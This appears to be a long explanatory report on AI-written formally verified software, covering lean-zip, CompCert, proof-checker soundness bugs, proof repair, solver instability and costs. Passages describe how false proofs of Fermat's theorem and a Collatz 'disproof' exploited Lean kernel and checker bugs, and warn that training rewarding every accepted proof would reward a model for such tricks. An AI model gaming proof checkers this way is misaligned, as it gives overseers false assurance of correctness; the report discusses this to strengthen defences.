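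Many people who work on verification think specification is now the bottleneck. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the cost of writing specifications as the main constraint on adoption. Tolmach and Klaus have an interest in the claim because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but Dalal reached the same conclusion as a customer of the technology. His team spent most of its time on the statements and definitions.

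The usual reply is that reading a short specification is still much easier than reading long code. Dalal's experience supports this. A full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean, but he found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. The whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation without AI. Specification can therefore be the bottleneck even while the total human work falls.

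How much easier the review becomes depends on how short the specification is. The console theorem for xv6 is far simpler than the kernel and programs it covers. But seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code, and CompCert's is about 70% as long as the compiler. For a function as small as `Max`, the specification may be nearly as long as the program. Even a long specification makes review somewhat easier, because it leaves out the details of how the program works.

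A short theorem can also hide a serious fault in its assumptions. Late in the xv6 project, a theorem about crashes assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, rather than with whatever was on the disk when the power failed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed it showed that files survive a crash. Rocq accepted the proof because the theorem was true as stated. An agent had noted the problem in a design document, but in a long list of minor details that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it when they asked an agent to archive their finished projects and it reported that this one still had work left.

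## What can still go wrong in a verified component?

A verified component can still crash, leak secrets or return a wrong answer, even with the right specification and a valid proof. The cause may be in its trusted computing base, in unproved code around it or in a property that nobody stated. lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, shows where these failures arise, because someone tried to break it with more than 100 million test inputs.

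### lean-zip under attack

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that a great many programs use to compress data. Leonardo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean gave the job to Claude, with little guidance and no special tools. Claude wrote a readable implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved its main properties. The most important one is a round-trip theorem:

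*for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level, compressing the data and decompressing the result gives back the original*

The compression format has no such size limit. Claude needed a bound to finish the proof and picked one that was big enough. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers show a newer version in which the caller sets the limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent was asked to break lean-zip, a verified library. All the theorems and documentation were deleted first, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory error in lean-zip's own code.

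The theorem explains only part of this result. It applies only to files that lean-zip compressed itself, and most of a fuzzer's inputs are malformed. Even without the theorem, Lean prevents most memory errors, because a program normally can't read an array element without either a proof or a run-time check that the element exists.

Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To hold n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. That sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this buffer overflow, which was present in every version of Lean 4.

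The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This parser used the size stated in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. The author had meant to test only verified code and included the archive parser by mistake, which is easy to do when people call the library verified. The parser had no theorems even in the original library.

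Lean's developers fixed the buffer overflow within days. According to the release notes for version 4.29.1 (Lean, 2026), the faulty code now stops with an out-of-memory error, and the developers added overflow checks to similar memory allocations elsewhere in the runtime. This prevents the memory corruption, but an attacker can still stop the program by supplying a false size. The parser needs its own check to prevent that, and it is unclear whether lean-zip has one yet.

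### The same pattern in software that people verified

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. They found none in CompCert's proved optimisation passes (also noted on kirancodes.me), while every other compiler they tested had errors in its optimiser. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time.

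CompCert's record is much stronger evidence than lean-zip's, because Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, compared with roughly 13 days of fuzzing for lean-zip.

Another fault in CompCert is harder to classify. For functions that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof allowed this because CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC instructions mistakenly left out the limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

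*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reading and testing the code of three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. None were in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the protocol to the operating system, sending its packets and writing its files. In Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while updating its saved state could lose data. Three were in specifications, including IronFleet's, which lacked an exactly-once requirement, and two were in the verification tools.

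In all of these systems, proof seems to have worked where people applied it. The faults were concentrated at the boundaries of the verified code, where testing is also most useful. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

A Lean function can have two versions. Proofs use the logical definition, but the compiler may substitute a faster, hand-written version that is supposed to do the same thing. If the two differ, a theorem about the function can be true even though the compiled program doesn't satisfy it.

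Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a difference in a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely high position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The security firm found this while using GPT-5.6 for code review. It then used Lean's `native_decide` command, which runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof. The ordinary method proved that the extracted part was empty, and `native_decide` proved that it wasn't. Using this contradiction, the firm wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean accepted.

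Lean's developers corrected the memory-safety part within about three hours and the rest in five days. `native_decide` adds an extra axiom to any proof that uses it, so anyone who suspects such a proof can check by listing its axioms. Users had found a similar bug in December 2025, and one of them says in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that `native_decide` is well known for such problems. But avoiding `native_decide` protects only the proof, because a verified program that called the faulty string function would still have run the compiled version.

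The most thorough remedy is to prove the theorem about the binary, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. Until recently, most people could not do this. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt in July to prove Arm assembly code equivalent to Lean functions, using several language models and a model of the processor from AWS. The attempt worked for tiny functions and then got stuck. One small example that came with the processor model needed more memory than the author's computer had. Three months later, Anthropic published its binary proofs for 123 libraries.

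A remedy that takes less work is to use a smaller translator. Lean's slides describe SampCert, a verified library that AWS uses in production to add random noise to data and protect privacy. Its code bypasses the Lean compiler because the developers wrote their own tool to extract it, so they have to trust that tool instead.

A binary proof also applies to only one binary on one kind of processor, and it depends on a model of the hardware. That model can be wrong. The official RISC-V model contained an error that the xv6 project exposed, and comparing a model with real chips can miss such errors. Proofs about the software also don't cover hardware faults, such as a memory chip flipping a bit.

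### Assumptions and unproved neighbours

The shop's `Withdraw` function requires n to be positive, and its proof covers only calls that meet this requirement. Suppose an unproved web page passes on a request for −3 items when 5 are in stock. Since −3 is less than 5, the function reports success and returns 5 − (−3) = 8. The proof is still valid, but the shop's stock count is now three items too high.

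Dafny would reject such a call from other Dafny code, but it cannot check a caller written in another language. Developers usually guard against this by testing the precondition when the function is called. Testing that a number is positive is easy, testing that a list is sorted is slower, and some preconditions are impossible to test. For example, a function can't check by itself that no other program will change its data while it runs.

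The theorem itself can also contain assumptions, and a buyer is unlikely to look for them there. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines SP1, a system that runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran correctly. Its makers announced in October 2025 that they had verified its implementation of 62 instructions against the official RISC-V model. Gunton ran the standard RISC-V test suite on a later version, and it failed two of the 64 tests. One was for an instruction that SP1 had never implemented, and the other was for JALR, which was among the 62 instructions announced as verified.

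JALR should set the last binary digit of the address it computes to 0, but SP1 left out that step. With a register value of 201 and an offset of 4, the sum is 205 and the program should jump to 204. SP1 rejected this legal jump because it checked 205, which isn't a multiple of 4. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover this case.

According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would allow the assumption to be proved. Proving it would not have exposed the bug either, because the theorem covers only runs that SP1 accepts, and SP1 rejects this one. Somebody would also have had to prove the converse, that SP1 accepts every correct run. The practical harm is probably small, since compilers almost never produce such jumps.

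Gunton's remedy is to list everything the theorems rely on. For SP1, this includes four axioms, one of which states that an optional memory-protection feature is off. The theorems don't apply when it is on. Testers can use the list to decide where to look, but somebody has to understand it and keep it up to date. Several of SP1's assumptions make sense only to someone who knows both the circuit and the processor.

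A library's developer and its critics sometimes disagree about which code has been verified. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a company called Cryspen, including the partly verified libcrux. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software then reported three that it says are in the verified code, two of them in ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. That count comes from one side of a bitter dispute and may not hold up. Still, customers should be able to look up which functions have a proof without asking either party.

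### Properties that nobody stated

Suppose a function checks a password guess letter by letter and stops at the first wrong letter. It always returns the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first three letters are correct than one whose first letter is wrong. An attacker who measures the time can therefore work out the password one letter at a time. A postcondition about the returned value can't rule this out because it doesn't cover running time.

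De Moura gives the example of an AI system that rewrites a library for encrypted connections and introduces a branch that depends on the secret key. The library still passes every test. A separate proof can rule out this flaw by showing that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. The proof needs a model that includes branches and memory addresses, and it should cover the compiled code, since a compiler can add a branch that isn't in the source code. Even then, timing can leak a secret, because some processors take longer to operate on certain numbers and the model leaves this out.

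A specification can just as easily omit resource use. Lean changes an array in place if nothing else refers to it, and otherwise copies the whole array. Theorems about the output stay true either way, but ImperialViolet warns that one forgotten reference can ruin a program's speed. Language models proved several properties of its author's Zstandard decompressor in about 20 minutes, but the decompressor is ten times slower than the standard tool.

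A team can prove a bound on a program's steps or memory if the model of the program counts them. It can also impose a limit from outside, as an operating system does when it stops a program that uses too much memory. An outside limit protects the rest of the machine, but the user of the stopped program still gets no result. The output limit in lean-zip's newer theorem may help against small files that expand until they fill memory, but the theorem only guarantees that data within the limit comes back intact.

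Safety properties don't cover progress. Showing that a server eventually replies requires a liveness proof, which usually relies on an assumption about the server's environment, such as that the network delivers a message if the server sends it often enough. If a cable is cut, the assumption fails and the proof doesn't apply.

### Flaws in the proof checker

A bug in a proof checker is potentially the worst of these faults, because it can invalidate any proof. Lean's kernel is fairly small, but in the summer of 2026 people found several such bugs in it, often with the help of AI.

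Lean's developers fixed the first flaw on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The flaw did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The "disproof" relied on another kernel bug, which, according to Lean's notes on the fix, also worked against comparator because comparator uses the same kernel.

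The false proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which is independent of Lean's kernel and written in Rust. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation. While processing certain type definitions, Lean's kernel dropped a parameter that the definition never used, without checking its contents. nanoda did check the parameter, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug and failed to verify a type name in expressions that take a field out of a structure. The proof used both bugs by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the parameter that the kernel didn't check.

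The current version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a short version of the proof. They then checked the kernel more widely, and Lean's notes for 10 August list 12 fixes and precautions. Two of these, including the Collatz fix, closed bugs that could let a false proof past comparator.

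Independent checkers are still the best countermeasure, since a false proof then has to exploit a different bug in each one. Ordinary testing is not enough because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, bugs that let a checker accept false proofs are rare and tend to be in places the developer never thought to test. A second checker helps because its developer may have thought of those places.

The second checker has to be really independent, though. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because it follows the official kernel's treatment of these definitions. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as not really independent.

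Lean Kernel Arena compares proof checkers on the same tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program, in languages from Rust to COBOL. Each is tested on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while nine others accepted at least one. Running a second checker takes little computing time. The official one needs about 34 minutes of processor time for mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest needs about one minute. But a perfect score is mainly evidence against mistakes somebody has already thought of, because those are the ones in the tests.

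Another approach is to verify the checker. The *Lean4Lean* project has proved parts of its checker correct and found one soundness bug in the process. That proof is also written in Lean, so checking it still relies on a Lean checker.

These bugs hardly matter for a proof written in good faith. The Collatz proof depended on passing a malformed definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input checks would have rejected it, and an honest author has no reason to do that. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for stumbling on such a trick. A team that accepts proofs from AI systems therefore has good reason to run a second checker and keep both checkers up to date.

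## What happens to the proof when the code changes?

A proof covers one version of a program. After an edit, the proof may no longer fit the code, and the team has no guarantee about the new version until someone repairs the proof. seL4's developers once needed about a person-year to re-verify a single improvement. According to *It's Time* (2016), they commit to re-verifying every change to the main version of the kernel, so they only want changes that make it more general. That policy works for a kernel, which can change slowly, but it would not work for a component that an AI system rewrites several times a week. Whether generated code can stay verified therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to repair the proof after each change.

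In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program is easier than verifying the original. Donaldson (2026) quotes their critique in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* and thinks this argument would be much weaker if AI systems could repair proofs largely on their own.

### How a correct program loses its proof

A function's proof can break when the contract of a function it calls changes, even if the code of both functions stays the same. Suppose someone deletes the postcondition in the shop's `Withdraw` function that guarantees a refused request leaves the stock unchanged. Dafny uses only the contract of `Withdraw` when it checks a caller, so it now rejects a checkout function whose proof relied on that postcondition.

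Proofs also depend on how the code is arranged. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small Lean programs, used Lean to confirm that each new version was equivalent to the original, and reran the old proofs. When they moved the whole body of a function into a new helper function, only 2% of the proofs written by people still worked, compared with between 10% and 25% of those written by three specialised AI provers.

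Most of the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its body and simplifying the result. After the code is rewritten, the body is just a call to the helper, so Lean has nothing to simplify and stops. Mandiga and Li could try adding the helper's name to an existing line of the proof in 139 of the failures, and this fixed 109 of them. These programs are very short, though, and a large proof may need the same repair in many places.

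Recompiling can have a similar effect on a proof about a binary. If the compiler adds a four-byte instruction near the start of a program, the functions after it may move by four bytes. A proof step that refers to address 5,000 then has to refer to 5,004, and the instructions that call the moved functions change too.

With an automated verifier, an unrelated edit can make a proof fail. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) describes a function that Dafny can no longer verify after someone adds a variable the function never uses. The solver searches for a proof using heuristics, and a small change in its input can send the search in a different direction. Upgrading the solver can also break proofs of code that hasn't changed.

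### Why solvers are unstable

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, trace one common cause to the way solvers apply general rules. Suppose a solver has these three statements:

*for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x)*

*f(0) > 0*

*f(3) < 0*

They contradict each other, because applying the rule to 0, 1 and 2 shows that f(3) is greater than f(0). But the solver could also apply the rule to 3, 4, 5 and so on forever. To prevent this, the solver gives each term a depth and stops at a depth limit. f(0) has depth 0, f(1) has depth 1 and f(2) has depth 2. With a limit of 3, the solver can still take the last step, from f(2) to f(3).

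A user might then add a second rule that leads directly from f(0) to f(2). This rule creates many new terms, so the user sets it to add 3 to the depth to discourage repeated use. If the solver reaches f(2) this way first, f(2) gets depth 3, the last step exceeds the limit, and the solver returns "unknown". Whether the proof succeeds therefore depends on the order in which the solver tries the rules.

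Cebeci and colleagues fix this by defining a term's depth by the shortest way of reaching it, regardless of which way the solver tries first. Z3 has included their method since version 5.0. On a set of queries already known to be unstable, it reduced this kind of failure by 94% but timeouts by only 2%.

Timeouts are the other common failure. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, shuffled the order of statements in solver queries, which doesn't change their meaning, and ran 60,000 of the shuffled versions with a 20-minute limit. They called a query unstable if the solver finished some versions in time but not others, or if the variation in running times was at least as large as their average. With the solver Z3, 8% of randomly chosen queries from one type of verification tool were unstable, as were 29% of the hard ones. In a random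 sample from another type of tool, no queries were unstable with Z3.

The queries came mostly from tools that work differently from Dafny and Verus, so the percentages may not apply to those two. But even a low rate of instability causes trouble in a large program. If 1% of 1,000 proof obligations are unstable, ten could fail after any edit. Donaldson reports that engineers working on AWS's verified authorization engine found that brittleness grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

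Harder queries were also less stable, so dividing a difficult proof into easier steps should help it keep passing as the code changes. It also helps to limit Z3 by its own count of work done, which Dafny's documentation describes as more reproducible than running time. With a time limit, a proof that passes on a developer's computer may fail on a busy server.

A team can avoid solvers altogether. AWS engineers first modelled Cedar, a language for access-control policies, in Dafny, where small edits and minor tool updates caused timeouts. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, they then spent six months building a model in Lean and proving its main properties. Using Lean removes the solver's instability, but Lean proofs can still break when the code is rearranged, as Mandiga and Li's experiment shows.

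### What agents have repaired

The best measurements come from the xv6 kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof to a new version of the source code 26 times, and each time the compiled kernel changed. They could measure 25 of the updates:

| | Agent time per update |
|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 minutes |
| Median | 35 minutes |
| Average | 95 minutes |
| Slowest | 12.2 hours |

The median update took two prompts from a person and changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof, counting only lines written by agents and not those generated by scripts. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. At the average time per update, a component that changed every working day would need about 400 hours of agent time a year.

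That estimate is probably too low for generated code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in xv6 apart from fixing bugs, so most of these repairs followed small edits to a mature program. Replacing the file system's design would require a largely new proof. Even adding a check to the source code required the agent to change a specification as well as the addresses, and that update was the slowest, taking almost a third of the total time.

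A proof can also need repair when nobody has changed the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a SPARK program for copying memory safely that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the prover could not verify it. He knew how to fix the proof, by finding the failed checks, giving the prover more time and adding hints, but he expected this to take several days and kept putting it off.

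An AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few hints about strategy. Ochem then asked for a proof that was easier to check, and the agent reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. This is one success, reported by the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK. The program was also a good candidate because it already contained assertions explaining why each step was correct. An agent repairing a proof without them would have to work out again why each step is correct.

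### Keeping repairs small

If a function's code changes but its specification doesn't, only that function's proof needs repair, whereas changing the specification may also break the proofs of every caller. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their project because so many files depended on them. While working towards the theorem about `echo hello world`, they repeatedly found that a specification was too weak, and each attempt to strengthen it and retry the proof took about an hour.

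For the same reason, researchers extending seL4 try to avoid changing its existing proofs, which had grown to well over a million lines by 2023. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes a plan to prove that the kernel prevents certain leaks through timing. The researchers developed this part of the argument in a separate model because changing the main specification would have disrupted proofs throughout the system.

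The xv6 project's separate proof files also let several agents repair different functions at once without overwriting each other's work. The agents wrote scripts for the most repetitive repairs. Proofs now refer to functions by name wherever possible, and a script looks up each function's current address in the binary. Other scripts regenerate the descriptions of the machine instructions and correct the distances between instructions. Agents then only have to work on the steps that the scripts can't fix.

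Waiting for the checker can take longer than writing the repair. Some of the xv6 proof files took several minutes to check, and an agent working near the end of one had to wait after each attempt while Rocq rechecked everything above its edit. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a tool that saves Rocq's state and resumes checking from the first changed line. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, also reports from earlier projects that shortening the time between an edit and its result makes people more productive, even if the quick check is less strict. A team that uses a less strict check still has to run the full one before it accepts the change.

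### The cost of rechecking everything

A full check of the xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes on a virtual machine with 24 processor cores. In Rocq, the main proofs take 56 of those minutes, and listing the axioms the final theorem depends on takes 17. One machine could run about 17 full checks a day. That is enough for xv6, but a team whose agents make hundreds of changes a day would have to check them in batches or use more machines.

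At the same rate, the machine would take more than six days, roughly estimated, to check all 180 million lines of Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries. But a change to one library would require rechecking only that library's proofs, which would take about an hour and a quarter on average.

Checking times can fall a lot. When an agent translated the xv6 proof into Lean, the new version had about half as many lines and took about a fifth of the time to check. Part of the gain came from cleaning up the proof during translation. Agents also tend to spell out each step, which keeps checking fast but makes the proof mention more details of the code, so an edit may break more steps. For people, the faster checking would not be worth the tedious repairs, but it may be for agents that can repair hundreds of similar steps.

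Rechecking also seems to be cheaper than running a language model. Most of the agent's hour on Ochem's program went to running the prover, which he considers much less expensive than running the model.

### Which changes need a human decision

A repair that leaves the specification and its assumptions unchanged can go ahead without a person, because the checker will reject it if it is wrong. A person has to decide when the change alters what the software should do. Here is how that would work for the shop:

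| Change | Effect on the specification | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Move the stock check into a helper function | None | None |
| Install a new version of Z3 | None | None |
| Refuse requests for more than ten items | The promise to fill any request that the stock covers is now false | Whether the limit is right, and what callers should do about it |
| Accept orders for items that are out of stock | "Stock is never negative" may now be false | Which rule should replace it |
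| Record each customer's name in a log | None, because the specification doesn't mention logs | Whether the log needs a specification too |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because the old proof still holds after the change. A team that asks for human review only when the specification changes would never look at the log. This problem is most common with weak specifications, which are also the easiest to maintain. A rule that a program must never crash, for example, can stay the same through any number of new features, which makes it convenient for code that changes quickly.

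Changes to the trusted computing base also need a decision. Tests of the xv6 hardware model showed that an emulated disk could complete the kernel's requests out of order, which the model did not allow. When the researchers corrected the model, the disk driver's invariant and proofs had to change too. An agent can make those repairs, but somebody has to judge whether the new model describes the hardware correctly.

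*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail a change that made an invariant false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. It groups objects by age and usually examines only the young ones, since most objects are needed only briefly. To do this safely, it must find every pointer to a young object that is still in use.

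In the original version, programs could not change an object after creating it, so an object could point only to objects that already existed. The proof relied on old objects never pointing to younger ones. The developers then allowed programs to update objects, which made such pointers possible, and the new collector keeps a list of them.

OpenAI's Codex agent proposed a new invariant, that every pointer from an old object to a younger one is on the list. Wang accepted it after checking that it matched how the collector was supposed to work. Finishing the proof took 59 hours of agent activity and 415 prompts over 12 days, on top of earlier work by people.

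Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the assumption that no old object points to a younger one. The proofs were valid, but the guarantee for the C code excluded exactly the programs the new feature was meant to support.

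## What does a verified component cost now, and when does it pay?

Repairing proofs is one of four costs of keeping a component verified. The team also pays for the specification, the first proof and the computer time to check it. In return, it avoids some of the losses that bugs cause and some of the review and testing it would otherwise do. Over a component's life, verification pays if:

*specification + proof + checking + upkeep < losses avoided + review and testing replaced*

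### What belongs in each term

Most of the cost of a specification is people's time, because somebody has to decide what the component should do. Drafting is cheap, at an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per C program for the system described in *SpecAgent* (2026), but a person still has to read the result. The cost of the proof consists of model fees, machines, the time people spend supervising the agents, and failed attempts. Checking the proof is cheap. The 81-minute check of the whole xv6 proof would cost a few dollars in rented computer time. The cost of upkeep depends on how often the code changes.

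Verification saves the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost, but only for failures that the specification rules out. Entrepreneur's *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?* mentions an incident in March that lost Amazon's shop 120,000 orders. Amazon blamed its recent outages on bypassed approvals, missing guardrails and changes deployed without formal review. A proof about one component might not have prevented any of these problems.

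Kleppmann framed his December 2025 prediction in nearly these terms. He expected AI to shrink the proof term, which had made verification too expensive for most software, and to enlarge the last term, since people would otherwise have to review all the code AI writes. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct so that nobody needs to read it, just as nobody reads a compiler's machine code. He concluded that verification would become mainstream and that habit would soon hold it back more than technology.

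He was right about the proof term. He also wrote that writing a specification is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand, but that comparison no longer helps much when a model writes the proof. The specification may now cost more than the proof. He did not discuss upkeep, and he compared proof only with human review, not with cheaper automatic checks.

Developers may also not be doing the review that a proof would replace. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code review tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. For developers who skip review, a proof saves no review time, so it has to recover its cost through the losses it prevents, which are probably larger because the code is unreviewed. Where teams do review the code, the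 saving could be very large. Entrepreneur describes a financial company whose output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines of code a month with AI tools, leaving a million lines waiting for review.

### The bill for xv6

Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that verifying the xv6 kernel cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions. The work also used several rented machines, but they don't give the price of those. The subscriptions alone come to at most about 45 cents for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines.

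Their own time cost much more. Together they spent at most one working year, which comes to as much as $140,000 at the rate the seL4 team used. They typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. Half had 13 words or fewer, and in these they only asked for the next proof. They used the long ones to settle design questions.

The $3,000 is also a flat price for subscriptions, so a company that pays per token (a word or piece of a word) would get a very different bill. The agents produced 235 million tokens of output and took in 174 billion tokens of input. The input is so large because the model reprocesses the whole conversation at each step. Nearly all of the input, 171.8 billion tokens, came from a cache, and providers charge less for cached tokens.

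At assumed prices of $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens, the output would cost about $12,000, the new input $25,000 and the cached input $172,000. These prices are too high for the many routine tasks that ran on cheaper models.

| | With subscriptions | At the assumed token prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | Under $3,000 | About $210,000 |
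| Researchers' time | Up to $140,000 | Up to $140,000 |
| Total per line of xv6 | About $21 | About $52 |

Either total is far below seL4's $362 a line, which also included writing the kernel. Both leave out the rented machines, about 9% of the agent sessions (whose records are lost), and the years of other people's work on the Iris logic and the processor model. Both would also be too low if a company could not hire people like Kaashoek and Zeldovich at an ordinary salary. But a second kernel should cost less, because about a fifth of the lines the agents wrote (265,000 of 1.27 million) are not specific to xv6.

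### Why estimates vary so much

Without the published figures, an outsider might have estimated the cost for xv6 from another large proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens for 13 million lines, or roughly 460 tokens a line. At this rate, the 1.6 million lines for xv6 would take about 740 million output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that would cost $37,000, or $5.50 per line of the kernel.

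The recorded output was less than a third of that, about 150 tokens a line. The estimate also leaves out input tokens, which make up most of the cost at token prices.

The number of output tokens per line of proof also varies between proofs of the same theorem. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that 1,000 agents proved Fermat's theorem again in November, in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first proof had taken, but their proof was only a seventh as long, so the rate rose to nearly 1,100 tokens a line. The agents had a newer model and started with definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. A team that estimated token use from proof length would therefore have expected the November run to use far fewer tokens than it did.

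The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries. РБК-Украина reports that a typical proof is 600,000 lines long. At $50 per million output tokens, the output for a proof of that length would cost about $4,400 if it took as many tokens per line as xv6, and $32,000 if it took as many as the second Fermat proof. These rough extrapolations again exclude the cost of input tokens.

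Prices per theorem vary even more. In *VERITAS* (2026), small models attempted 244 benchmark theorems for less than a cent per theorem. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports average costs of $0.36 and $1.03 per proof obligation on two sets of C programs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies another system's average of $12.60 per problem by the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4, for a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million. At $0.36 to $1.03 each, the same goals would cost between $25,000 and $144,000. None of these systems has proved seL4, and the benchmark problems may be easier or harder than seL4's proof goals.

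A few hard obligations account for much of the money. In the lemma discovery experiments, half of the obligations in the cheaper set cost 7 cents or less, a fifth of the average. Some proofs are never finished. Fiducia describes a Rocq proof that Claude worked on for four days in April, through more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing. The API fees came to about $3,000, as much as the subscriptions for all of xv6, and five lemmas were still unproved. If one attempt in three succeeds, a finished proof costs three times as much as an attempt on average, so a budget based on published successes will be too low.

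People who have succeeded report large savings in labour. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. Those 15 person-months would cost about $175,000 at the seL4 team's rate. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that translating a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq to Lean, with proof that the translation is correct, took two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

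In a more ordinary example, the blockchain developer Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company guesses that AI agents could now do over 95% of the work and cut the time to less than a week. The savings in all three comparisons are in proof work, and two of the comparisons rely on a company's estimate of work that nobody did.

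### How the verdict changes

The shop's `Withdraw` function shows how much the payoff from verifying a component depends on who uses it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an engineer's day costs $600, and writing and reviewing the specification takes two days. The proof costs a few dollars, which can be ignored. Each time the shop changes its rules about stock, somebody spends half a day on the specification. Without a proof, there is a 5% chance each year of a bug that the specification would have excluded. The bug costs a shop $2,000 in refunds, so the expected loss is $100 per shop per year.

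| Where the function runs | Rule changes per year | Cost in the first year | Loss avoided | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop | 0 | $1,200 | $100 | No |
| A platform with 100 shops | 0 | $1,200 | $10,000 | Yes |
| A platform with 100 shops | 50 | $16,200 | $10,000 | No |
| A platform with 1,000 shops | 50 | $16,200 | $100,000 | Yes |
| One pharmacy, where the bug would cost $2 million | 50 | $16,200 | $100,000 | Yes |

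The team pays for the specification and the proof once, however many people run the code, so the number of users strongly affects whether verification is worth the cost. Those users count only if they adopt the verified version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk investment and asks for concrete adoption plans.

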